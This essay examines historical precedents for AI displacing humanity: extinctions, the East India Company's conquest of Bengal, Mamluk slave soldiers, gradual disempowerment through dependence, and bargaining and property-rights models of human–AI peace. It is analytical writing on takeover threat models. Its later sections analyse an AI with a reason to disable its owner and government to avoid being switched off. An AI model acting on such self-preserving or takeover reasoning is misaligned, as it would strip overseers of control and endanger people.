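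The hunters need not have noticed that they were driving a species to extinction. If a hypothetical herd of 100,000 animals can grow by at most 2% a year and hunters kill 3% a year, the herd shrinks by about 1% a year. Over thirty years a hunter would see it fall by a quarter, which he might mistake for a run of bad seasons. After seven centuries, fewer than 100 animals would be left. Big mammals are vulnerable to this because they breed slowly, whereas mice can replace heavy losses within a season.

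Like mammoths, humans breed slowly. But there are more than eight billion of them, they live almost everywhere, and they can notice a decline and organise against its cause. The hunters also wanted the animals for meat, whereas an AI would have to harm people in some other way, such as by taking the land or energy they need.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the most interesting case because they were so like us. They made tools, controlled fire and had brains as large as ours. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. Modern humans spread through Europe from about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago.

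One explanation is competition. Modern humans may have had wider social networks, which would have let groups get help or borrow ideas from far away. They may also have had better clothing or weapons. A small advantage in births or survival would have been enough, since it had thousands of years to add up.

Another explanation is that there were never many Neanderthals. Their DNA shows signs of small, isolated groups and, in places, close inbreeding. In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues ran simulations to see whether such populations could have died out without competition from modern humans. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest populations. But when they added the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population and random variation in births and deaths, populations of every size they modelled could disappear within 10,000 years.

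Interbreeding suggests that the larger modern human population partly absorbed the Neanderthals rather than simply replacing them. People whose ancestors come from outside Africa get about 1–2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and many Africans have a smaller amount. Different people carry different fragments, so much more of the Neanderthal genome survives across humanity than in any one person. Some Neanderthals must have joined modern human groups and raised children there.

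These explanations can all be true at once, but they have different implications for AI. If modern humans outcompeted Neanderthals, then a group with a small advantage can eventually displace another with very similar minds. If Neanderthals died out because they were few, the case has little relevance to a species of eight billion. Absorption has no obvious equivalent, since people and software can't have children together. No one has shown that Neanderthals were less intelligent, so their extinction is weak evidence that intelligence was the deciding factor.

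Modern humans, who eventually displaced the Neanderthals, had also failed before. They lived in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago and then disappeared from the area, and Neanderthals lived there afterwards. An observer at the time could reasonably have expected the Neanderthals to prevail.

### Cats, emus and mice

Cleverer creatures don't always get their way. In *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asks how Stephen Hawking would have got an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking could not have persuaded the cat to get in, even if he had studied cats for the rest of his life. Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but his genius would not have helped him much. Cegłowski argues that an AI on a server would be in a similar position to Hawking, because it would have no hands and would have to rely on persuasion.

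Cegłowski's other example is Australia's "Emu War". In 1932 the army sent soldiers with machine guns to protect farmers in Western Australia from about 20,000 emus. The birds scattered whenever the shooting started. The officer in charge claimed fewer than 1,000 kills, and the army gave up.

Matthew Gray answered these points in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). An AI with an internet connection can trade shares, rent computers and hire people, so it could pay someone to put the cat in the carrier. People are also much easier to influence than cats, because they take jobs, follow arguments and give in to blackmail. On the emus, Gray argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. Humans, for example, once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

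The later history of emus supports Gray. In 1934 the government offered hunters a bounty instead, and they claimed it for more than 57,000 birds in six months. The smaller emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island had already died out in the nineteenth century, after Europeans arrived. Emus are still common on the mainland, but that is because Australians never seriously tried to exterminate them. Similarly, a cat can avoid being put in a carrier, but humans still decide whether most pet cats breed.

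Rats are harder for this view to explain, because people have been trying to get rid of them for thousands of years, with better and better methods, and they still thrive in human cities. Malaria parasites, which have no brains, still kill hundreds of thousands of people a year. Gray expects human dominance to keep growing as knowledge accumulates. The eradication of smallpox is a good example of this, but it came after the disease had killed people for many centuries. A more intelligent species may therefore win eventually, but it may take a long time and may not beat every opponent.

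Carlsmith raises a related problem with his own comparison. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice, so a large gap in intelligence is not enough for such control. Perhaps humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees didn't, such as the ability to pass on and improve technology. If so, humans and advanced AI would both be above it, and the comparison can't show how much a further gap would matter.

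### Intelligence or accumulated culture

The obvious candidate for what lies above the threshold is culture, meaning the knowledge, tools and institutions that people inherit and add to. Carlsmith notes that a single human with no education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Cegłowski similarly argues in Idle Words that Intel's best chip designers, if stranded on a desert island, would need centuries before they could begin making microchips again. He thinks people who fear AI mistakenly treat intelligence as something in individual heads, when it is spread across a whole civilisation.

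Russell agrees with much of this. In the Mindscape podcast episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he describes how people plan using ready-made actions such as "get a PhD" or "email someone". Most of these come from culture and were not invented by any individual, so "the intelligence isn't really in the individual human".

The timing also supports the cultural explanation. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time humans were uncommon animals with no power over the fate of chimpanzees. Human brains have not grown much since then, but human knowledge has grown enormously. Still, culture can't be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee given the same access to human culture as a university student would learn very little from it. Humans seem to have needed unusual minds to start accumulating culture, and most of their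 later power seems to have come from that culture.

Gray thinks this makes AI more worrying. In his reply to Cegłowski, he suggests thinking of a server farm as a crowd of Einsteins, one on each machine. When one learns something, the others can have it almost at once, and they all start with everything humans have written down. Carlsmith likewise notes that AI agents could form groups and develop technology. If powerful cultures come from large, well-connected populations, AI systems could be very good at creating such cultures.

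But a weaker group can sometimes adopt the stronger group's culture. Native Americans took up guns and horses, whereas gorillas could never read a human book or use a human tool to defend their forest, so the gap between humans and gorillas is not simply a larger version of the one between Cortés and the Aztecs. People can read what an AI has discovered and use one AI system to check another. This makes their position more like that of the Native Americans, at least while people can still understand and use what AI systems produce. The comparison is only partly comforting, because copying the technology did not save Native American self-rule.

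*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it, and that these threats arise soon after the trait appears. By this standard, humans are not yet a proven success. But even if humans eventually destroy themselves, that won't help the species they have already displaced, and an AI could likewise ruin its own prospects after ruining ours.

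Carlsmith considers the most important difference to be that people can control many aspects of how they build and train AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. He leaves open whether that control will be good enough.

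## The view that displacement comes from inside, through dependence

People also control what work they give to AI systems. Banks, hospitals and software companies adopt them voluntarily because they are useful. Some writers therefore think AI is more like a servant, ally or contractor who gradually becomes indispensable than like an invader or a rival species. Harari's story of the British king and his Anglo-Saxon mercenaries is an example.

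A takeover of this kind can happen without a secret plan. The helper may be sincere at the start, and the employer may benefit from handing over each new task. But eventually the employer may be unable to manage without the helper, and the helper, or whoever controls it, can then change the terms. To judge whether a historical case fits this pattern, we need to know what the employer gained at each step and how long it could still have backed out.

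### The East India Company in Bengal

In 1624 the Mughal emperor, who ruled much of India, allowed the English East India Company to trade with Bengal through a single port. According to Aitchison's official compilation, *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds*, the Company got permission in 1652 to trade without limits or customs duties for 3,000 rupees a year. Bengal gained too, because the Company paid for Bengali cloth largely in silver. The Mughals could still cancel the arrangement. When the Company went to war in the 1680s over duties and extortion by officials, the emperor Aurangzeb ordered the English out of his dominions. The Company lost its trading posts, came close to ruin and had to make peace.

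In 1698 the English East India Company bought the rights to three small towns, including Calcutta, where it later built a fort. In the 1740s and 1750s it fought its French counterpart in southern India, where both companies trained Indian soldiers (sepoys) and lent them to local princes in return for money and land. Alivardi Khan, the nawab (governor, and by then effectively the ruler) of Bengal, may have seen the danger. In a letter included in Muir's *The Making of British India* (1915), a Company official, J. Z. Holwell, claims that Alivardi advised his grandson about the English in 1756, a few days before he died: "Suffer them not, my son, to have fortifications or soldiers". Holwell heard this at second hand and had reasons to blame Alivardi's family, so the speech may be an invention.

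The grandson, Siraj-ud-Daula, captured Calcutta that June after a siege of a few days. But the Company now had ships and soldiers at Madras, so losing Bengal was less likely to ruin it than in the 1680s. An expedition under Robert Clive and Admiral Watson retook the city in January 1757. In February Siraj-ud-Daula signed a treaty that restored the Company's privileges and let it fortify Calcutta.

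Some of the most powerful men in Bengal then asked the Company for help against their own ruler. They included Mir Jafar, the army's paymaster, and the Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in the province. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them sepoys, against an army of roughly 50,000. Much of that army never fought, because its commanders were in the plot.

Mir Jafar became nawab at a price he couldn't afford. He had promised compensation of 177 lakh rupees (a lakh is 100,000), about £1.8 million, but the treasury turned out to hold about 150 lakh. He also gave the Company's officials large presents, including £234,000 for Clive, and agreed to pay for the Company's troops whenever he asked for their help.

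A week after the battle, Clive assured Mir Jafar that the English would leave government to him and return to commerce. Eighteen months later Clive wrote to William Pitt, the minister directing Britain's war with France, that 2,000 European soldiers would allow the Company "to take the sovereignty upon themselves". Muir, who admired the British Empire, thought the traders never planned their conquests. That was probably true of the directors in London, who wanted profits and saw provinces as a burden, but Clive's letter makes it hard to believe of him.

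Mir Jafar soon found that he couldn't defend Bengal without the Company. In 1758 the Mughal emperor's son invaded the neighbouring province of Bihar with about 40,000 men, and Mir Jafar had to send for Clive. The next year, according to Aitchison, he secretly encouraged the Dutch to send seven ships, hoping to balance one European company against another. Clive frightened him into ordering the ships to leave, then used the order as a pretext to attack and capture them. In 1760 the Company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Kasim, who gave the Company three districts in return.

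Mir Kasim came closest to escaping dependence on the Company. He saved money and trained a disciplined army. The Company's employees were ruining Indian merchants by using its customs exemption for private trade, so he abolished the duties for everyone. The Company's council in Calcutta demanded that he restore them for Indians, and war followed in 1763. Clive later admitted that after two years of reform, Mir Kasim had been nearly strong enough to defy the Company. But it drove him out of Bengal, and at Buxar in October 1764 it defeated him and his allies, the nawab of Oudh and the Mughal emperor Shah Alam.

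The arrangement probably became irreversible with Buxar. In February 1765 a new nawab handed the defence of Bengal entirely to the Company. In August, Shah Alam granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. In return he got territory around Allahabad and a promise of 26 lakh rupees a year. The money was attractive because the nawabs had paid him so irregularly, but he had also just lost a war, and the historian William Dalrymple, in Open's *The First Predator*, calls the grant an "involuntary privatisation". Cast in Stone's *1765, The Grant of Diwani* explains that the Company spent the taxes on its trade and its wars. Bengal's taxes now paid for the goods the Company took away and for the soldiers who kept it in power.

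Clive planned to convince the nawab that the Company's troops were "his best, his only support". The Company still used the nawab's officials to govern, but it needed him less and less. His allowance fell accordingly, from about 54 lakh rupees in 1765 to 42 lakh in 1766, 32 lakh in 1770 and 16 lakh in 1772. British officials later concluded, in *Abstract of Letters from India 1870*, that his fall differed from an ordinary conquest only in that he was "too weak to resist the changes".

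Ordinary Bengalis had no say in these bargains, and they did much worse than the nawab. The Company's demands for revenue led to severe oppression of peasants in some districts. In 1770 a famine killed perhaps a third of the population, and Muir thought harsh tax collection and profiteering by Company employees had made it worse. In 1772 the Company began to manage the taxes directly, and over the next few years it took over the courts and the rest of the government. According to History News Network's *William Dalrymple's Case Study*, the politician Edmund Burke described the Company as "a state in the guise of a merchant".

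The Company repeated the method elsewhere in India. In 1765 the nawab of Oudh agreed to pay for any Company troops who came to his aid. The bills grew, and in 1801 a later nawab had to give up about half his territory to settle them. The Company annexed the rest in 1856.

This history is limited evidence about dependence for two reasons. First, the Company could always find a partner because the local elite was divided. Its bargains each appealed to a particular person, such as a would-be nawab or a banker who feared the current one, but were often bad for Bengal as a whole. Second, the Company had to fight at the decisive moments. It used its allies' dependence to fund its army and make the battles easier to win, but dependence alone never gave it a province. AI systems that people rely on only for office work would be in roughly the position of the Company in 1700, which had plenty of trade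 and few soldiers. The precedent becomes more worrying if people also put AI in charge of weapons, policing and public money.

### The Manchus and the Mamluks

In April 1644 a rebel army led by Li Zicheng took Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself. The Ming general Wu Sangui was guarding Shanhai Pass, at the eastern end of the Great Wall, against the Manchus, a north-eastern people who had fought the Ming for decades. With enemies on both sides, Wu let the Manchus through the pass, and together they defeated the rebels. The Manchus then occupied Beijing and enthroned their own six-year-old emperor there. Their dynasty, the Qing, ruled China until 1912.

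Wu benefited from the bargain for almost thirty years. The Qing made him a prince, and he ran the south-western province of Yunnan almost as a private kingdom. When the Qing tried to end this arrangement in 1673, he rebelled. He and his allies overran much of southern China, but the Qing crushed the revolt by 1681. Miller compares the Manchus to an AI that people put in charge during an emergency and can't remove afterwards. The comparison is useful because desperate people have little time to think about what will happen after the emergency. But the Manchus are a poor precedent for a helper that seems harmless and depends on its employer, because Wu knew they were enemies with their own army.

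The Mamluks began in a much weaker position. Their name comes from the Arabic for "owned". Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought large numbers of boys, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and had them converted to Islam, trained as cavalry and then freed. They had no relatives in Egypt and owed everything to him, so he trusted them more than his other troops.

In 1249 a French crusade landed in Egypt, and al-Salih died while it was advancing on Cairo. The Mamluks did much of the fighting that defeated the crusaders, and in April 1250 the Egyptians captured the French king, Louis IX. By then al-Salih's son Turanshah had arrived to take the throne. He promoted his own followers and threatened his father's men, so in May a group of Mamluks killed him. Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until 1517.

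This is one of the closest historical parallels to AI, because the sultan chose his soldiers' training to make them loyal. The training seems to have worked during his lifetime. But the soldiers were loyal to him rather than to his family, and this became visible only after he died, when they were the strongest force in the country. People who train AI systems face a similar problem, since a system that behaves well under one set of conditions may not under another.

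However, rulers in the Islamic world used slave soldiers for about a thousand years, and many of these rulers kept their thrones. The Ottoman sultans depended on the Janissaries, an infantry corps originally recruited by taking Christian boys from their families. The Janissaries overthrew several sultans but never replaced the dynasty. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps after building up a loyal artillery force. He succeeded where Mir Jafar had failed because he had found a substitute, which makes dependence much easier to reverse.

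### Losing within the law

Most displacement in modern economies involves no violence. A well-run firm wins customers from a badly run one, which shrinks or closes. The differences between firms can be large. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

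Management explains part of the gap. In a study published in 2007, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 management practices, such as tracking output and rewarding good workers. Firms with higher scores were more productive and more likely to survive. Success might lead to good management rather than result from it, so Bloom and colleagues later ran an experiment with Indian textile firms. They gave some plants several months of free management consulting, and productivity there rose by 17% in the first year. Within three years the firms that got the help were opening more plants.

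Stronger businesses can replace weaker competitors quite quickly. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from more productive shops opening and less productive ones closing. But badly managed Indian textile firms survived for years behind tariffs and other barriers to competition. A more capable competitor therefore tends to win where customers are free to switch, and may not where such barriers stop them.

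The losers in such contests usually keep most of what matters to them. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, and those who also own shares in the winner may come out ahead. Creditors divide what is left of a bankrupt firm under court supervision. Workers can look for jobs at the winning firm or elsewhere, but they are the least protected. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when their firms were in trouble suffered long-term losses averaging 25% of their earnings.

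These protections suggest that being outcompeted needn't be a disaster, but they may not carry over to AI. They work because the winners obey courts they do not control, and because the winners need staff and customers, who have so far been people.

Whole classes have also lost power lawfully. In the early nineteenth century, landowners dominated both houses of the British Parliament. The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats to industrial towns such as Manchester. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, tariffs that had kept up the price of British grain. Starting in the 1870s, cheap American grain drove the price of wheat down by more than half, and rents fell with it. The Parliament Act of 1911 took away the House of Lords' power to veto most laws, and in 1999 Parliament removed all but 92 of the hereditary peers from the Lords.

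Many aristocrats nevertheless stayed rich, and some gained from the change. In the 1760s the Duke of Bridgewater was already making a fortune from a canal that carried his coal to Manchester. The Duke of Westminster's family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia, in central London. Even aristocrats who lost money could buy railway tickets, vaccines and other things that no medieval lord had.

British landowners fared better than French or Russian nobles. The French nobles lost their privileges in a revolution that killed some of them and drove many more abroad, and the Russian nobles lost their estates after 1917. Britain was different partly because the industrialists who displaced the landowners also wanted secure property. Many industrialists bought country houses, and their children married into the old families. AI systems could help run an economy without sharing any of these interests.

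### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) present the best-known version of this view as applied to AI in *Position*, the conference version of a paper usually called "Gradual Disempowerment". They argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI ever tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why governments, economies and cultures serve people as well as they do. People have some direct control, because they vote and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think institutions also serve people because they can't function without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who will be harder to get if it neglects its population too badly. A company needs workers, who can resign. If AI systems can do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less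 reason to do what people want.

Competition would push everyone toward relying on AI. Suppose two banks use AI to approve loans. At the first, an employee checks each decision, which takes a day, while the second lets the AI decide within a minute. If customers prefer the faster bank, the first will have to drop the checks or lose business, even though neither bank wants humanity to lose control. The same pressure would apply to governments and armies, and losing control in one area would make losing it in another more likely. For instance, people with less economic power would find it harder to influence politics.

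The nawab's shrinking allowance is a small-scale example of this mechanism. The Company cut it by 70% in seven years as it came to need his name and his officials less. But the payments never stopped, and in 1876 Aitchison recorded that the nawab's successor was still receiving 16 lakh. The Company also kept minting coins in the Mughal emperor's name until 1835, long after the emperors had lost all real power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that formal authority can survive after real influence has gone. For example, elections could continue in a country where the winners no longer decided anything important.

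Oil states offer a modern comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, argues that governments funded by oil have little incentive to look after their citizens, and that governments funded by AI taxes would have the same problem. The paper wrongly claims that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are fairly rich, and their governments provide subsidies and public jobs, although citizens have little say in how they are ruled. Norway, which also has a lot of oil, has remained one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found any. Governments that don't need their people's labour can therefore still treat them well, especially if strong institutions are already in place. This somewhat supports the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments lose their reason to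 do so.

Depending on others doesn't always mean being ruled by them, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also notes. City dwellers would starve without farmers, but farmers don't run cities, because there are many farmers, they compete with each other, and they need things that cities make. Bengal's position was worse because the East India Company had shut out the French and the Dutch. But many suppliers might not help with AI. A bank could switch from one company's AI to another's and still have no people who knew how to approve loans.

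*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does depend on AI becoming better than people at nearly everything. If AI stopped short of that, institutions would still need people for the remaining work, and those people would have bargaining power. However, AI's recent progress gives little reason to expect a halt.

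### Would a peaceful loss of power be bad?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, accepts most of this forecast. He thinks humans will probably lose power to AI even if progress is gradual and governments regulate it strictly, but he disagrees that this would have to be bad.

Barnett compares humanity to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who might have kept their dominance for a few more decades by holding back industry. But they were individuals with different interests, and many gained more from industrialisation than they lost. Over time they also came to care more about the welfare of other people. Barnett expects humans to benefit from AI in a similar way and to come to see some AI systems as people.

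Arithmetic supports the part about benefits. If the world economy became ten times larger and the human share fell from 100% to 20%, people would have twice as much as before. But growth doesn't multiply everything. The amount of land would stay the same, and the owners of the other 80% could outbid people for it.

Barnett also asks us to imagine robots that are made of silicon but behave and feel exactly as humans do. He sees no reason to object if they lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth, because we don't object when other humans do so. Anyone who fears a peaceful takeover by AI should therefore be able to say what makes it morally different from this case. The challenge is fair, but the example assumes away much of what people worry about, since nobody knows whether real AI systems will have feelings.

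In the same discussion, another participant replied that people are responsible for what kind of AI they create, much as they would be for a nursery of babies who were certain to become very powerful. That participant also feared that a peaceful takeover might not stay peaceful for humans. AI systems in control might decide that humans used too many resources, reduce their rights by legitimate means, and eventually keep a small population in something like a nature reserve. Barnett answers that the humanlike robots might do this too, since humans have often committed genocide against each other. That is true, but it hardly makes the prospect less alarming. His argument is most persuasive against the idea that human control is valuable for its own sake, and does much less to address worries about what would happen to people after they lost control.

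### Dependence on AI today

Some evidence already exists about how people become dependent on AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for cases where the chatbot might distort a person's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they became more common over time, and users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. The study also suggests that before AI replaces people outright, teams of people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If team members largely adopt the AI's judgements, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

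Companies can come to depend on AI before anyone has decided that they should. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A different House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

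The chairmen write that replacing adapted versions of the AI models "can take months of work", and that finding them is harder than finding a piece of equipment, because companies rename them and build them into other products. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report as saying that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, but the chairmen's foreword says this about the earlier technologies. The chairmen also report that the terms are changing now that the models are popular, and that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements.

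The chairmen want to promote American models, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger. The dependence they describe is also milder than the nawab's. A business that has downloaded a model can keep running its copy whatever the developer does, whereas the Company could withdraw its troops from the nawab. Switching to an American model may be slow and expensive, but it is possible. The business would then no longer depend on China, but it would still depend on AI as much as before.

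## The view that stronger parties usually trade with weaker ones

A stronger party that profits from trading with a weaker one has a reason to leave it in place. The East India Company bought cloth in Bengal for more than a century before Plassey and, apart from one disastrous war, didn't try to conquer anyone there. Writers who are optimistic about AI regard trade as the normal pattern and conquest as the exception that needs explaining. They expect AI systems to keep trading with people even when the systems could defeat them.

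### The bargaining model of war

The theory behind this view comes from political science. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders would ever fight, since war is costly and risky for both sides. If they could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree to that result in advance and share what the fighting would have destroyed. Scholars had explained wars by what the winner stood to gain. They now also had to explain why the two sides had failed to find a deal. An essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, compares this change to the Copernican revolution, in form if not in importance.

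Suppose two sides are dividing a pot worth 100. The stronger side has a 90% chance of winning a war, the winner takes the whole pot, and fighting uses up resources worth 10 on each side. On average, the stronger side would get 90 − 10 = 80 from a war and the weaker side 10 − 10 = 0, so neither would fight to change a split that gave the stronger side between 80 and 100. The width of this range, 20, is the total value of the resources a war would use up. In general, if the stronger side wins with probability *p* and war would use up *a* of its resources and *b* of the weaker side's (as shares of the pot), the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. If both sides agree on the odds, some peaceful split is better for both whenever war would use up any resources.

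Peace of this kind can still be very bad for the weaker side. If each side starts with 50, the stronger one would rather fight than leave things as they are, because fighting is worth 80 to it. It can therefore demand another 30 or more, and the weaker side does better by giving in. The nawab of Oudh gave up half his territory in 1801 without a battle. The model therefore gives good reason to doubt that war will happen, but much weaker reason to doubt that displacement will.

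The weaker side's prospects also get worse as the gap in power grows. If the stronger side's chance of winning rises to 99% and its losses from fighting fall to 1, it will accept nothing below 98. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025) applies the model to AI, but only to systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks it doesn't apply to a person stepping on an anthill, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting.

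### Property rights and the fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi gives a reason why even very powerful AIs might leave people with more than the minimum. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded. He proposes letting AI systems earn wages, own property and sign contracts once they have stable goals of their own. An AI with savings would then have something to lose. If AIs took human property without consent, every other owner would have reason to fear being next. Owners would work and invest less, so there would be less for the AIs to buy with what they had taken.

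Assadi's main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and would easily win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi thinks they don't do this partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because nobody in the other states would feel safe afterwards.

He also points to Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized peasants' grain between 1918 and 1921. In an interview, he said industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation can't explain all of these losses. But Lenin retreated from the policy in 1921, which suggests he thought it was doing serious damage.

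In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, Filan objected that humans wouldn't be in Alaska's position. People in Ohio can imagine suffering the same fate as Alaskans because they are so similar to them. But in the future Assadi describes, AIs do all the work and humans live off their investments. AIs could expropriate everyone who produced nothing, and any AI with a job would know that its own property would be safe.

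Rulers have sometimes seized one group's property without alarming all other owners. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land, a large share of the country's total. The Crown later seized the chantries, smaller foundations that paid priests to pray for the dead, so other religious bodies were right to be afraid. But the gentry didn't panic about their own estates. They bought monastic land from the king and kept it even after his Catholic daughter Mary came to the throne.

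Assadi replied to Filan that no AI can count on always having a job. Today's most useful systems will eventually become obsolete and will then live off their savings, just as humans do. A rule that lets others rob the useless is bad for "anyone who's planning to retire at some point". Even a group of AIs that never expected to become obsolete might refrain from robbing the useless, because the weaker AIs it employed could strike or demand higher wages.

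How well this protects people depends on how much they own. Suppose humans hold a tenth of all wealth and AIs hold the rest. Taking the human share would make the AIs about 11% richer. An AI that otherwise expected its wealth to be safe, and cared only about its average wealth, should refuse to take part if doing so added more than a 10% risk of later losing everything. If humans held only 1% of the wealth, an added risk of more than 1% would be enough to deter it. The arrangement is therefore most fragile early on, when humans own most things, although they would also be better able to defend themselves then.

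Filan objected that AIs may be much easier to upgrade than people, in which case they needn't fear obsolescence as people do. The best AIs could also take the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves on them, whereas the rest of America couldn't fill Alaska with copies of its own citizens. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first. They agreed that it is unclear how easy this would be.

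Filan also worried about a chain reaction, because once one AI has broken the rule, the others have less reason to keep it. He imagined each AI having a 0.5% chance of trying to break the rule. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is 63%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police each other.

The way humans treat animals poses a problem for Assadi's argument. If fear of being next made the strong protect the weak, people who expect AI to overtake them should be reluctant to eat pigs. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general public, but that most of them still eat meat. Assadi answered that pigs don't respect anyone else's rights either, and that most people have never thought about the example they might set for AI. He added that perhaps he should go back to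 being vegetarian.

Assadi uses the example of an ice-cream seller to answer the worry that AIs might cooperate in ways too complicated for humans to join. Amazon organises hundreds of thousands of people with legal structures and software that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it doesn't steal his cart. Assadi thinks people can similarly keep the property rights they understand while AIs make more sophisticated arrangements among themselves. One weakness of the comparison is that the seller is also protected by police and courts that Amazon doesn't control. If AIs ran the police and courts, people would have to rely on the AIs' goodwill or their fear of setting a bad example.

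Amazon and the seller also developed under the same laws. Assadi considers this essential. He interprets the histories of the Aztecs, Indians, Cherokees and Tasmanians as showing that total expropriation is rare and most likely when very unequal societies meet without a common legal system. He therefore wants AIs to join the human property system while they still need it. If a single AI suddenly became far more capable than everyone else, it would have nobody to reassure and no reason to respect property. Assadi puts the chance of the runaway software improvement that could produce such an AI at 5–10%.

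He expects slower progress partly because AI abilities are uneven. When he wrote in January 2026, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight or shop online. AI agents now make purchases for their users, so AIs may need humans for less time than he thought.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, an earlier proposal for AI rights by Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, begins with the present law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner will want to switch the first one off. An AI that foresees this has a reason to disable its owner and any government that would side with the owner, and people who foresee that have a reason to act against the AI first.

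Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side either attacks, trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other, or leaves it alone. They chose the payoffs for illustration, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

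If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If the AI leaves them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same is true for the AI. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. Laws that punish AIs for misbehaving wouldn't help, because further punishment wouldn't deter an AI that already expects to be deleted.

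Salib and Goldstein argue that a law against deleting AIs would be unreliable. Humans would still make the AI work for them, and would have to treat it well enough that it got more from obeying than the 1,000 it could get from a war. They would also need to keep more than 3,000, or they would gain nothing by making it work. A total of 5,000 meets both conditions if humans get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500, but no split of 3,999 would. Every improvement in the AI's treatment leaves humans with less, so an AI would have good reason to doubt that the law would last.

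Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time. Today its owner could take that computing time away, so Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They rely on a long series of ordinary deals, each small enough for a court to enforce, rather than one contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other. If either side broke that contract, there might be no court left to hear the case. If each ordinary deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have gained by a successful attack.

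This result depends on both sides valuing the distant future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of giving later gains less weight, and write that including it would generally just require more deals. But if each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the prize for attacking. As long as an attack is possible, the total value of future trade has to exceed what a successful attacker could seize.

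Peace still requires trust. Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 rather than nothing. Contract rights therefore make peace possible but not certain. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by choosing peace only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83%.

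Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between groups of people. Saumitra Jha found less Hindu–Muslim rioting in Indian towns that had been medieval trading ports. He attributed this to Muslim merchants' connections across the Indian Ocean, which Hindus could neither copy nor seize. This supports the general idea, but it is hard to think of a human skill that AIs could never copy.

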